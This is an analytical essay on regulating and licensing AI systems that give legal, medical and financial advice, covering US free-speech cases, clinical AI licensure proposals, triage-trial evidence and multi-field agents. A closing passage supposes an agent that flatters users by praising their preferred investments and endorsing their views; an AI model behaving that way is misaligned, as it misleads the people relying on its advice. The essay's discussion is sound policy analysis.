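American states face an obstacle that English regulators mostly do not. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge the freedom of speech, and much professional work consists of talking. The argument against licensing advice runs as follows:

1. Giving advice is speech.
2. A law that forbids unlicensed people to give it restricts speech.
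3. A law that restricts speech must pass a constitutional test.
4. So the licensing of advice must pass one, and may fail.

States used to resist the first premise by arguing that professional speech was a separate, less protected category. The Supreme Court rejected this in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a challenge to a California law that required crisis pregnancy clinics to give clients certain information. It recognised only two situations in which the state has more latitude to regulate professionals. The state may require businesses to disclose factual, uncontroversial information, and it may regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, as when a surgeon must explain the risks before operating.

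The US Supreme Court further strengthened the premise in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on 31 March 2026. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, challenged the state's ban on conversion therapy for minors, meaning attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity. She only talked with her clients, but Colorado said it was regulating a treatment. Eight of the nine justices held that the state could not turn her speech into conduct by calling it conduct, and that the law allowed counsellors to express only one view on the subject.

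The first premise now looks secure for a professional who only talks, but much less secure for one who also takes actions. Sending a prescription to a pharmacy is an act with its own consequences, and a state can regulate it without regard to the content of anyone's speech.

*Upsolve v. James* tests the other premises, and is the closest to the position of a legal chatbot. Upsolve, a non-profit organisation, wants to train volunteers who are not lawyers to help New Yorkers sued over debts. The volunteers would tell each person, for free, which boxes to tick on the state's one-page form. Participants in discussions held by the Federal Trade Commission in 2009 estimated that between 60% and 95% of consumers sued over debts lose because they never respond. The volunteers' advice would break New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice, and two federal courts have held that the ban restricts speech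 when the state applies it to them.

Everything then depends on which test applies.

| Test | What the state must show | Who applied it |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law is rationally related to a legitimate interest | The appeals court in *Chiles*, which the Supreme Court reversed |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law advances an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary | The appeals court in *Upsolve* |
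| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest | The first judge in *Upsolve*, whose order the appeals court set aside |

Laws that single out speech by its content must generally pass strict scrutiny, and they rarely do. In 2022 the first judge thought New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice was such a law, and let Upsolve's programme go ahead. The appeals court disagreed in September 2025. It held that whether the ban applies depends on the purpose, focus and circumstances of the advice, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026) puts it, so the ban has to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

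Berry and Greenberg persuasively reply that a volunteer may lawfully advise someone on managing a debt, but commits a crime by advising the same person on the debt's legal implications. The two conversations differ only in what the volunteer says, so it is hard to see how anyone could enforce the ban without examining the content of the advice.

New York won under the easier test when Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case on 5 March 2026. He reasoned that bad advice does most harm when it concerns one person's pending lawsuit, and that the ban leaves a great deal of speech unrestricted. Upsolve may publish its whole training guide, including its advice about when to tick each box. Its volunteers could advise individuals if they completed two semesters of law school and worked in an approved programme run by lawyers. A lighter training requirement might work as well, but under intermediate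 scrutiny the choice belongs to the legislature. Upsolve's lawyers at the Institute for Justice (2026) objected that the judge had in effect held that no evidence could ever help their client.

The Supreme Court declined to review the appeals court's decision on 30 March, the day before it decided *Chiles*. Upsolve appealed the dismissal, and that appeal was pending in June.

### What Chiles changes for licensing

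Bloomberg Law's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* argues that *Chiles* greatly reduces the power of professions and governments to limit what professionals say. That seems right for rules about what a licensed person may say. Even if most psychiatrists think a therapy is harmful, a state can no longer safely assume that it may ban a counsellor from recommending it.

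The ruling is less of a threat to the requirement to hold a licence. Justice Gorsuch wrote for the majority that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with the qualifications a person needs before practising, and that this does not give the state a right to dictate the person's point of view. New York's ban is of the traditional kind, and it applies whether the volunteer tells the man to tick the box or leave it blank. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law which restricts the content of medical advice without taking sides would raise a "different and more difficult question", and might not have to pass the strictest test.

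*Chiles* still offers Upsolve some support. The majority repeated that laws restricting speech by subject matter are presumptively unconstitutional, and that a law aimed mostly at conduct gets no exemption when the state applies it to words alone. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter, feared for the regulation of medicine generally. She quoted Justice White's statement in *Lowe* that governments do not lose their power over a profession whenever its practice involves speech. New York probably keeps its licensing law, but the appeals court's reason for applying the easier test is open to doubt.

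The rulings suggest that some ways of controlling AI advice are more likely than others to survive a First Amendment challenge. A ban on posing as a doctor resembles the old laws against fraud, which courts have long allowed. A required notice that the user is talking to a program discloses a plain fact. Lawsuits by injured people also fare better than bans. A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and the majority in *Chiles* thought such requirements may leave enough room for protected speech. The pastor's lawsuit may therefore be easier to defend than a law that forbade chatbots to discuss chest pain.

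### Are a program's answers speech?

Neither Upsolve's volunteers nor Kaley Chiles are software, and it is uncertain how far their arguments extend to a chatbot.

The best reason for protecting a chatbot's answers is that people want to read them. American free-speech law protects audiences as well as speakers. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices in a case brought by consumers who wanted to know the prices. The man sued over his credit card has a similar interest in learning which box to tick, and it does not depend on who or what wrote the answer. A ban on legal answers from chatbots also would not look much like a regulation of conduct, since the user receives only text.

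A developer can also claim that its model's replies are the developer's own speech. OpenAI publishes a document describing how ChatGPT should behave, trains the model to follow it, and decides which subjects the model will refuse to discuss. Those choices are somewhat like an editor's, although nobody at the company reads a reply before the user does.

The opposing argument starts from the Supreme Court's account of the First Amendment's purpose. In *Chiles*, the majority described the amendment as protecting every individual's right to decide "how best to speak", and based that right on a person's freedom to think. A chatbot told Dela Torre that her lawyer had been gaslighting her, and no individual decided that it should. If the reply expressed nobody's opinion, a state could forbid it without silencing anyone, and could treat the chatbot as a faulty product.

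OpenAI's defence in Illinois lends this some support. A company that tells one court its chatbot only predicts words, without knowledge or intent, will find it awkward to tell another that the same words are the company's own protected opinions. Claiming them as its opinions also makes the company look more like an adviser. It could still claim protection, since a publisher can do so for a book without knowing what any reader will do with it. The argument from the audience also does not require the chatbot, or anyone else, to have meant anything.

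The audience's interest seems to be the stronger consideration where a program only answers questions, so a court would probably apply some constitutional test to a licensing rule for chatbots. It is less clear whether the rule would pass, but one difference between software and Upsolve's volunteers helps the developer. Judge Kaplan upheld New York's ban partly because it silences people only until they qualify. A program cannot be admitted to the bar however good its advice becomes, so the same rule would ban it permanently.

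A state could fix this weakness by creating a lawful way for software to give advice. New York's exemption for supervised law students is an obvious model, and Garfield's use of named solicitors is similar. A state that let lawyers supervise a program and take responsibility for it could argue more convincingly that it was restricting incompetent advice rather than machines as such.

The First Amendment would protect an AI agent less than a chatbot, because the agent does more than speak. When Doctronic's system sends a prescription renewal to a pharmacy, the patient gets a drug as well as advice, and a state may control who supplies drugs. A developer might therefore have a constitutional right to let its model recommend a medicine to patients, but not to let it prescribe one.

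## Giving the licence to the AI system itself

Several American proposals would let software practise medicine legally under a licence that the AI system, or the company that runs it, could earn. They copy the stages of a doctor's career: an examination, supervised work, a licence for defined tasks, and regular renewal. The comparison with doctors is limited because a program's examination score may be a poor guide to how it will treat patients, and a supplier's update can change the program overnight.

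### The proposals

In *The Algorithm Will See You Now* (2018), the law professor Claudia Haupt argued that regulators of every advice-giving profession should start from the existing law on professional advice rather than assess each algorithm separately. Haupt's longer article *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019) developed the argument for medicine. It assumes that the human doctor remains the professional for now, and suggests only that a licence or certificate "might be considered" where a machine does work for which a human would need proof of training. Haupt's more practical demand is that doctors who supervise the software be qualified to do so, since supervision is useless otherwise. A medical licence does not show that a doctor can tell when software is wrong.

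Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argued for licensing the AI itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow jobs such as reading one kind of scan. Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, explains that a regulator can test such a tool on a finite set of tasks. But one language model can interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and counsel the patient, and several companies may have built it. Bressman and colleagues would therefore treat it more like a nurse practitioner, who works within a defined scope and often alongside a doctor. The AI would sit board examinations, then complete a "residency", named after new doctors' hospital training, at an accredited health system.

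Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, focus on systems that decide on care without a clinician reviewing each case. Their reason is that doctors are in short supply, and AI that helps them work faster can stretch that supply only so far, whereas a system that works alone adds to it. To qualify for a licence, a model must match or beat the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, plus any relevant specialty examination. Bergman gave Penn LDI the example of a rural clinic that has lost most of its doctors, where a model that qualified might be licensed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

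The Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, co-founder of the software company Palantir, has drafted *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) for states to adopt. The act would license the company, not the model, and its most autonomous class of service could diagnose, treat and prescribe any drug except controlled substances. Legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, and neither passed, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a commentary by the physician Azra Bihorac. The text can also reach legislatures through ALEC, a group that writes model bills for conservative state legislators, whose *Clinical AI Services Act* defines clinical AI in the same words.

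The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* would let an AI system count as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it and the state allows it to prescribe. The bill leaves nearly everything else to the FDA and the states. Representative David Schweikert introduced it in Congress in January 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview*.

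| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues | Cicero Institute | Healthy Technology Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of licensing | The AI system; each hospital then decides which licensed tasks to allow | One model in one setting | The company | The AI system |
| Entry test | AI board examinations for each competence | Human median on the medical licensing examination, plus specialty examinations | State benchmarks based on a reasonably prudent human provider | FDA clearance and state permission |
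| Permitted scope | Named tasks and patients, with a set degree of autonomy | Defined tasks in that setting | Depends on the illness and the degree of autonomy | Prescribing |
| Supervised practice | Pilot at accredited centres | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing cases | Two-year provisional licence; the state may require doctors to review cases | Not specified |
| Renewal | Benchmarks rerun every year | Every one or two years | Yearly performance reports | Not specified |
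| Who pays for harm | Clinician and institution for riskier or restricted work; developer for more autonomous work | The institution using the AI "carries real responsibility" | The company, with a temporary cap on some damages | Not specified |

### Whose record, and whose money

A doctor keeps a disciplinary record for life, but if a board suspends a model, its developer can retire it and apply again with a successor under another name. Bressman and colleagues want a public database of disciplined models, which would help much more if it also listed the developers. Starting afresh would be harder if the company held the licence, because the record would stay with the business and Cicero's bill requires background checks on anyone who owns 10% or more of the business.

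Bergman and colleagues suggest, with good reason, licensing a model for a single setting. They cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection, to show that a vendor's favourable reports do not guarantee good results on a hospital's own patients. But if 500 clinics wanted the same model, it would need 500 residencies. One national licence, followed by a local check at each hospital, would be cheaper and would catch many of the same problems.

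Licensing could help injured patients by making somebody liable. Tobey wrote in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) that American courts had almost universally refused to hold software engineers to the standards of doctors and lawyers. Under Cicero's bill, a company would owe a professional's duty of care whenever a patient reasonably relied on its licensed service. The company's insurance might still not cover every claim, because the bill's example of adequate insurance is $1 million per occurrence and $3 million in total. If one faulty version harmed 100 patients and a court awarded each $300,000, the insurer would pay at most $3 million of the $30 million.

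The bill also caps the damages that companies in the provisional stage owe for harms such as pain and suffering, provided they substantially comply with the Act and were not grossly negligent or worse. Patients would therefore have the weakest claims during the provisional stage, when faults are most likely.

Bressman and colleagues would make the supervising clinician and institution liable for riskier tasks, and the developer liable as the system gains autonomy on safer ones. This makes sense to the extent that the clinician had the last chance to stop the mistake. But the developer would pay mainly for small errors, even though it is best able to correct the model. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, published a liability brief in October 2026 that divides responsibility by each party's authority, information and ability to prevent harm. This approach is harder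 to apply but fairer, and after an unannounced update it would split the blame between the vendor and the manager.

Utah, where a company is already piloting automated prescription renewals, may adopt a stricter rule than Cicero's. On 24 November 2026 its AI office published draft legislation that would hold the company responsible as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft classifies a system by what it does before a licensed person has reviewed its output for that particular patient. A system that only drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis is assistive. A system that acts first and is reviewed later must follow an approved written protocol. A system that treats patients without meaningful review belongs to a separate autonomous class.

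### Should anyone call it a licence?

Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the FDA, objects to treating AI agents as clinicians. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) summarises his argument that an agent is "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people's health in a day than any clinician. Doctors in private practice also work for profit, so of these two points only reach sets agents apart from them. A hospital can train a new doctor on the job because one trainee sees a limited number of patients.

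Cicero's bill partly answers this by letting the state cap the number of patients during the provisional stage. However, it exempts any patient who consents if a doctor attests that they meet one of several conditions, such as having several chronic illnesses or living in an area short of clinicians. These patients may have the most to gain from the service, but many are also the easiest to harm, and the cap would protect them least.

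The AMA's October framework accepts a form of licensure for AI, which it defines as authorisation to work "in a defined clinical capacity", not as a licence to practise medicine. Its November policy, announced in *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, rules out licensing AI as a physician. Doctors have an obvious economic interest in this question, and under Cicero's bill, oversight must not protect the incomes of established professions. But the bill is quite generous to AI companies. Any new rule that materially restricted them would need six votes on a nine-member board, so the four members appointed for expertise in fields such as technology, ethics and administration could together block it. If the state missed its deadline for deciding on an application, usually 90 days, the company would get a temporary licence by swearing that it met the requirements.

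In the editorial *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) called the plan by Bressman and colleagues a "clever thought experiment". They doubted whether it would be easy to define who is responsible or to find regulators with enough expertise. Both doubts are reasonable, but they apply to almost any serious regulation of clinical AI. The examination is a more specific problem, because these proposals depend on it and device regulation does not.

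### High marks, and a trial with real people

Professional examinations stopped being difficult for AI models some time ago. The passing bar examination score that Nippon Life cites against OpenAI was achieved in 2023 by GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes language models' scores on medical licensing examinations as nearly perfect. A test with its pass mark at the human median would therefore exclude hardly any leading model. It might exclude a small, cheap one, which is worth doing, but a regulator could not use it to decide which of the leading systems to trust with patients.

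Bean and colleagues also tested what happens when ordinary people use these models. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three language models, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Participants said what they would do and which conditions they had in mind. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

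The models did well at naming conditions when the researchers gave them the whole scenario, and less well in conversation with a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, given the whole scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right course of action, given the whole scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
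| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. In every group that used a model, participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of their answers and chose the right course of action in fewer than 45%. The control group did just as well at choosing the course of action and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. More was lost after the model had given a relevant answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions on participants' final lists were correct. Participants were therefore only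 slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

This is strong evidence about those three models, but the participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may well ask better questions. But one newer product did badly even on written cases, where a user's confusion could not affect the result. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026 on 60 cases, each in 16 variations. The tool recognised strokes and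 severe allergic reactions, but underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. In some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised the patient to see somebody within a day or two.

Better-informed users may get more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, those with a language model made the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. Training does not guarantee such a gain, since Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both did worse than the model alone. A model's solo score therefore doesn't show how well different users would do with it. A licence should specify who will use the system, because the same model might be safe for medical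 students but useless to people without medical training.

### From a pass to safe practice

When an examining board admits a human candidate, it relies on an argument that it rarely has to spell out:

1. The candidate answered these questions correctly.
2. The questions were new to the candidate, so the answers show ability and not memory.
3. Someone who can answer them can also do the related tasks that the examination leaves out.
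4. The candidate will be about as able next month as today.
5. The candidate notices when a case is too difficult, and asks for help.
6. The candidate is therefore safe to practise.

The score shows only that the answers were correct. The board bases its other premises on long experience with people, and each of them is doubtful for a language model.

A model may have read thousands of old exam questions, with the answers, during training, whereas a student cannot memorise every past paper. This is the easiest problem to fix, because the board can write new questions and keep them secret until the test.

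Transfer to related tasks is a much bigger problem. A written exam can leave out ordinary conversation because medical schools teach students to interview patients and every candidate has been talking to people since childhood. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, the models could name the condition when they had all the facts, but often failed to get them from people who did not know which ones mattered. The models also answered 236 licensing-style questions about the same conditions, and their scores were largely uncorrelated with how well participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%.

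A board can usually assume that a doctor who recognises a brain haemorrhage once will recognise it again in a similar case. The two participants who sent nearly identical messages show why it cannot assume this of a model. In borderline cases, the odds that ChatGPT Health's recommendation would change also rose almost twelvefold when family or friends played down the symptoms, and most of the changes were towards less urgent care.

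As for knowing one's limits, in the same test, messages directing suicidal patients to crisis support appeared unpredictably. They appeared more often when patients described no specific method than when they described one, although a specific method usually signals greater danger. Patients may not recognise a model's limits either. One participant in the Oxford-led trial by Bean and colleagues explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

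### Human examinations are weak evidence too

Defenders of licensing AI can fairly reply that new doctors don't have to prove in a randomised trial that patients benefit from talking to them. Examinations predict human performance imperfectly too, and ASIC's 2012 study found plenty of poor advice from licensed firms. It seems unfair to demand much more of software than society accepts from humans.

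Software can also be tested far more than a person can. A board could repeat thousands of cases and vary their details, as a firm can when it tests its own service, to check whether the model's ability is stable instead of assuming it. The test of ChatGPT Health did something like this with its 16 variations, and found the influence of relatives on the model's answers, which an ordinary examination would not have revealed.

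This reply answers most of the premises, but not the one that test results transfer to real conversations. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the patients. The simulated patients got better results than the real ones, and their scores only weakly predicted how real people would do. Financial firms that test their services on simulated clients may therefore overestimate how well those services work for real ones. Running more simulations would make the scores more precise, but it wouldn't make them better predictors of how the system treats real people.

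Written tests are still useful, because failing one is more informative than passing. A system that sends half of the emergencies in a written test to the wrong place should not get a licence, regardless of claims about how it performs with real patients. A system that passes should go on to a trial with people. Bean and colleagues recommend such trials before any public release, and they are not prohibitively expensive. If 44% of people choose the right course of action without a system, a trial would need roughly 1,100 answers in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%. With two answers per person, that is about 1,100 people in total, fewer than took part in the British trial.

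The board would also have to decide what result is good enough. In *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Tanner (2026) reported that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy would be enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis, and said that nobody knows. The board could not settle this using accuracy alone, because on a ward where one patient in twenty has sepsis, an algorithm that never raised the alarm would be 95% accurate.

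Cicero's bill would compare the system with a reasonably prudent human provider, which is a sensible standard if patients could otherwise see one. In Bergman's rural clinic they might wait weeks for a doctor, so a somewhat worse system could still help. But it would have to be better than a search engine, and the models in the British trial were not. The state would gain nothing by licensing such a system, and its approval might lead patients to trust the answers more than they should.

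### Does an updated model keep its licence?

Doctors keep their licences as they learn and forget, because they usually change slowly and remain recognisably the same people. An AI system can change in several ways at once. The vendor may replace the underlying model, or the clinic may keep the model but change its instructions, the documents it consults or the programs it can use.

Small changes can matter as much as large ones. Suppose a clinic finds that its licensed system frightens patients, and adds the instruction "Keep replies short and reassuring". The model is the same one that passed, but it may now leave out the advice that patients should go to hospital if their pain gets worse. A licence for the model alone would still be valid, even though patients would no longer be getting the service the board tested. It makes more sense to license the model, instructions, documents and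 tools together.

If every edit cancelled the licence, however, clinics would be slow to correct mistakes. A clinic whose system gave out the wrong emergency number would have to either shut the system down or leave the error in place until the board finished its review.

None of the proposals fully solves the problem of models changing after they are licensed. Bressman and colleagues propose rerunning the benchmarks once a year, which would miss nearly every version of a model that changes weekly. Cicero's bill limits a company to uses consistent with the specifications and training data it has submitted to the state. Under a strict reading, the licence might not cover a retrained model, but the bill does not say when a company must submit a new version.

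The bill requires a company to keep a copy of every version it uses, including the instructions, for two years, so that the state can replay the decision in a particular case. But the company doesn't have to keep parts it cannot access, and the bill gives a general-purpose language model from another supplier as an example. A company that rented its model would therefore have to keep everything except the component most likely to have caused the mistake. Two years is also short compared with the bill's insurance requirement. A company must arrange insurance for claims that arrive after it closes, and this must last a year longer than the state's time limit on malpractice suits. Where that limit is two years, the company would need three years of insurance but only have to keep the copies for two.

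Medical device law handles this better, at least for foreseeable changes. Since the end of 2022, American law has let a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the FDA along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test them, and what risks they bring. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

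The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as a "substantial modification", so they do not require a new assessment. The UK's medicines regulator published non-binding principles for planning such changes with its American and Canadian counterparts in 2023.

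| Type of change | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned and accepted in advance | No new application | No new assessment under the AI Act | Joint principles support such plans |
| Significant and unplanned | Generally a new application | New assessment if it is a substantial modification | The principles do not settle it |

A plan of this kind could cover an addition to the list of drugs that a system may renew, because the manufacturer can say in advance which cases the change will affect and how it will test them. It is much less suited to a new underlying model, which may behave differently in any conversation. Such a plan also assumes that the manufacturer controls the change, and a company whose vendor updates the model without notice cannot promise the FDA that it will test the new version first.

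A licensing board could base its requirements on how much a change might affect. A company that corrects a telephone number might only have to record the change. If it gives the system new instructions, it might have to rerun the full set of written cases. If it replaces the underlying model, the board could return the system to supervised practice for a while.

Even a short return to supervision would be hard to combine with frequent updates. If clinicians had to review the first 300 consultations with each new model, and the clinic held 200 a week, a system updated weekly would never leave supervision. The clinic would have to use a vendor that kept each version unchanged for months, and accept that its patients would wait longer for improvements. This is probably the right choice for a licensed system, as long as the clinic can still make urgent corrections, because a regulator cannot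 renew a licence based on results from a model that no longer exists.

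## Whether licensing can cover an agent that advises in many fields

A board that licenses a medical system for one clinic knows roughly what patients will ask the system. This is harder to predict for a general-purpose agent, because a user can ask about pensions and prescriptions in the same sentence and then tell the agent to act on both.

### One divorce, one agent

Suppose a 46-year-old father of two is divorcing his wife. He has £300,000 in a personal pension, some shares and a half share in a house, and he isn't sleeping. One evening he asks an agent how to split the pension, what tax he will owe, how often he can expect to have the children, and whether a sleeping pill would help. The agent has access to his email, bank and pension account, and at midnight he tells it to go ahead.

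The table shows which licensing rules might apply if he lived in England or New York. Courts might disagree with some of the entries.

| What the agent says or does | Profession | England | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Offer her the house and keep your pension in the global share fund" | Law and investment advice | Anyone may give the legal half; the half about the fund meets the FCA's definition of advice, subject to the business test | Only a lawyer may give the legal half; the other half is investment advice |
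| "Transfer your shares to her before the tax year ends" | Tax, and law if it is part of the settlement | Anyone may say this | Mostly open to non-lawyers, unless it amounts to legal advice |
| "Don't take the pill on nights when the children stay, or she could use it against you" | Medicine and law | Probably needs no professional licence, though medical device rules may apply to the software | Probably needs a licence for both halves |
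| Applies to the court for custody | Law | Conducting litigation, which needs a licence unless the agent counts as his own tool | Practising law, with the same doubt |
| Obtains the pills | Medicine | Needs a prescription from an authorised professional | The same |
| Moves the pension into another fund | Investment | May need FCA authorisation | Probably makes the provider an investment adviser |

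The sentence about the house and the pension combines a lawyer's advice on a settlement with an investment adviser's recommendation to hold a particular fund. It can't sensibly be split in two, because whether the settlement is good depends on what the pension will be worth. The sentence about the pill gives medical advice for a legal reason.

In England, licences matter mainly when the agent acts for someone rather than just advising them. New York also restricts much of the advice to licence holders, as far as the First Amendment allows. To follow the rules, an agent would have to know where the person asking lives before it answered.

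Agents with some of these abilities are already on sale. In December 2026 Fortune reported that OpenAI had opened its Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects. According to CNA, Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's rival agent, within a month and a half.

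Regulators have had little time to adjust. The UK's competition, finance, data protection and communications regulators coordinate through a forum called the DRCF. Its paper *The Future of Agentic AI*, published earlier in 2026, described current agents as mostly needing close supervision and handling only tasks of a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim.

### The argument for extending licences

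Someone who wants to extend professional licensing to the father's agent has to defend five premises:

1. A system can tell the fields apart in conversation.
2. Examiners can certify the agent's competence field by field.
3. Somebody can be made to answer for its mistakes.
4. A regulator can confine a sanction to the field where the fault lies.
5. The protection is worth more than the access people would lose.

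If all five conditions hold, the agent could have one licence for each field, as a person can qualify as both a doctor and a lawyer. The first four conditions hardly matter without the fifth.

### Telling the fields apart

An agent can follow a field's rules only if something detects that the conversation has entered that field. A classifier that labels 98% of messages correctly would have a 55% chance of mislabeling at least one message in a 40-message conversation, assuming its mistakes are independent. The father's most important messages are the hardest to label because they mix fields.

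But more than one label can apply at once. The sentence about the house and the pension could be subject to both a lawyer's duties and an investment adviser's, as it would be if a human with both qualifications said it. The harm from a wrong label also depends on what the label requires. The provider can reasonably treat every doubtful message as regulated if that only means keeping a fuller record, but if the agent must refuse to answer, excessive caution deprives the father of useful advice.

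Duties from two fields are harder to combine when they conflict. Suppose a man with insomnia is in a legal dispute with his wife. His investment adviser should ask about his health, because he might need his savings sooner if he has to stop work early. His family lawyer might prefer to keep his insomnia out of any file that his wife's lawyers could ask to see. With separate advisers, he can choose what to tell each of them. A single agent that does both jobs may keep everything in one history, so a licence would have to specify which parts of that history the agent may use for each kind of advice.

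An agent's actions are much easier to sort by field than its statements. A fund switch goes to a pension provider, a custody application to a court and a prescription to a pharmacy, so a program can tell them apart almost perfectly. The premise that an agent's work can be divided by field therefore holds well for its actions but only roughly for its statements.

### Certifying one field at a time

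Even within medicine, examinations are weak evidence of safe practice, and passing a separate examination in each field doesn't show that an agent can handle the interactions between fields. If a client is divorcing, a tax examiner might approve advice to transfer shares before the tax year ends, and an investment examiner might approve advice to sell the ones that have doubled in price, but a family lawyer would warn that moving assets during a divorce can look like hiding them. The number of pairs of fields to test rises from ten for an agent that advises in five fields to 190 for one that advises in twenty.

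No human adviser passes such a test either. The father's solicitor, accountant and doctor would each be licensed for their own work, and he would have to notice any conflicts in their advice himself. The agent at least has the facts in one place, which may be its greatest advantage over them. It would be odd to refuse it a licence for failing to do something the present system leaves to the client.

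Examiners could also skip most of the 190 pairs, because people don't combine fields at random. Divorce, death, redundancy and serious illness each tend to raise a predictable mixture of questions. A board could write its cases around those events and have a lawyer, a financial adviser and a doctor mark each conversation together. That would be expensive, but it would test the agent on the work people want it for.

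The number of licences is a bigger obstacle, at least in the United States. Each state licenses its own doctors and lawyers, so an agent would need 100 licences to practise just those two professions nationwide. A new version of the model could put all of them in doubt at once. To avoid this, a developer would need a national licence or an agreement among the states to accept one another's tests.

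### Who answers for the agent

Several companies might be involved in the father's loss. One trained the model, another built the agent, another supplied the connection to his pension account, and the pension provider carried out the instruction. The law firm Ashurst calls this the "many hands" problem in its account of the DRCF's paper. It becomes harder to identify who is responsible as agents interact and errors spread between them.

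The DRCF's reply, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, is that no UK regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. Model providers should help with monitoring and emergency controls, the companies that build systems should adapt those controls to the setting, and whoever deploys the agent should oversee it in use.

This rules out a bad excuse but doesn't settle who should compensate the father. The division also suits a business that deploys an agent better than it suits a consumer. The father chose the permissions and gave the order, so a provider might argue that he deployed the agent himself. But he is the person least able to supervise it, which is why he asked it for advice.

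A licence could help by making one company responsible to the user for everything the agent says and does, and letting it recover money from the other companies involved. ASIC already takes this approach with advice firms that outsource their algorithms. The natural choice is the company the father subscribes to, because he knows who it is and it decides what the agent can connect to.

The pension provider could also prevent some of the harm. Albu reports that the FCA wants financial firms to prepare for customers who send an agent in their place. Firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payment instructions. A pension provider that telephoned customers before letting any agent move £300,000 would stop some of the worst mistakes, whether or not the agent had a licence.

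Responsibility is also divided among regulators. The DRCF's own example is a retail assistant that raises concerns for all four of its members at once, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026). None of the four licenses lawyers or doctors. DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement of 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal agents and what the four are doing about them. On 16 November the four wrote on the same subject to the Chancellor, the secretaries of state for digital affairs and for business, and the AI minister. DRCF (2026) does not list the ministers responsible for the courts and for health among the recipients, although the father's agent would deal with both.

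According to *Latest Agentic Score* (Loosemore, 2026), the letter complained that companies' engagement with regulators "has not been consistently early or open". Loosemore, who writes about digital government, makes a similar complaint about the government itself. To his knowledge, nobody senior has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. A family court that received the father's application would have to decide whether to treat it as his own, and having a rule before such applications arrive in large numbers would help.

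### Confining the sanction

The FCA might find that the agent praises whatever investment its user already favours, and bar it from giving financial advice. But the tendency to flatter may well be in the model rather than specific to finance, in which case the same model would go on assuring the father that his wife's demands are unreasonable and that he knows best how many pills he needs.

The regulator can at least remove some of an agent's abilities without affecting others. An agent that has lost its connection to pension accounts can still book a doctor's appointment. Restricting what it talks about is harder, because a user whose agent will no longer discuss funds can ask it what a sensible friend in his position would do with £300,000.

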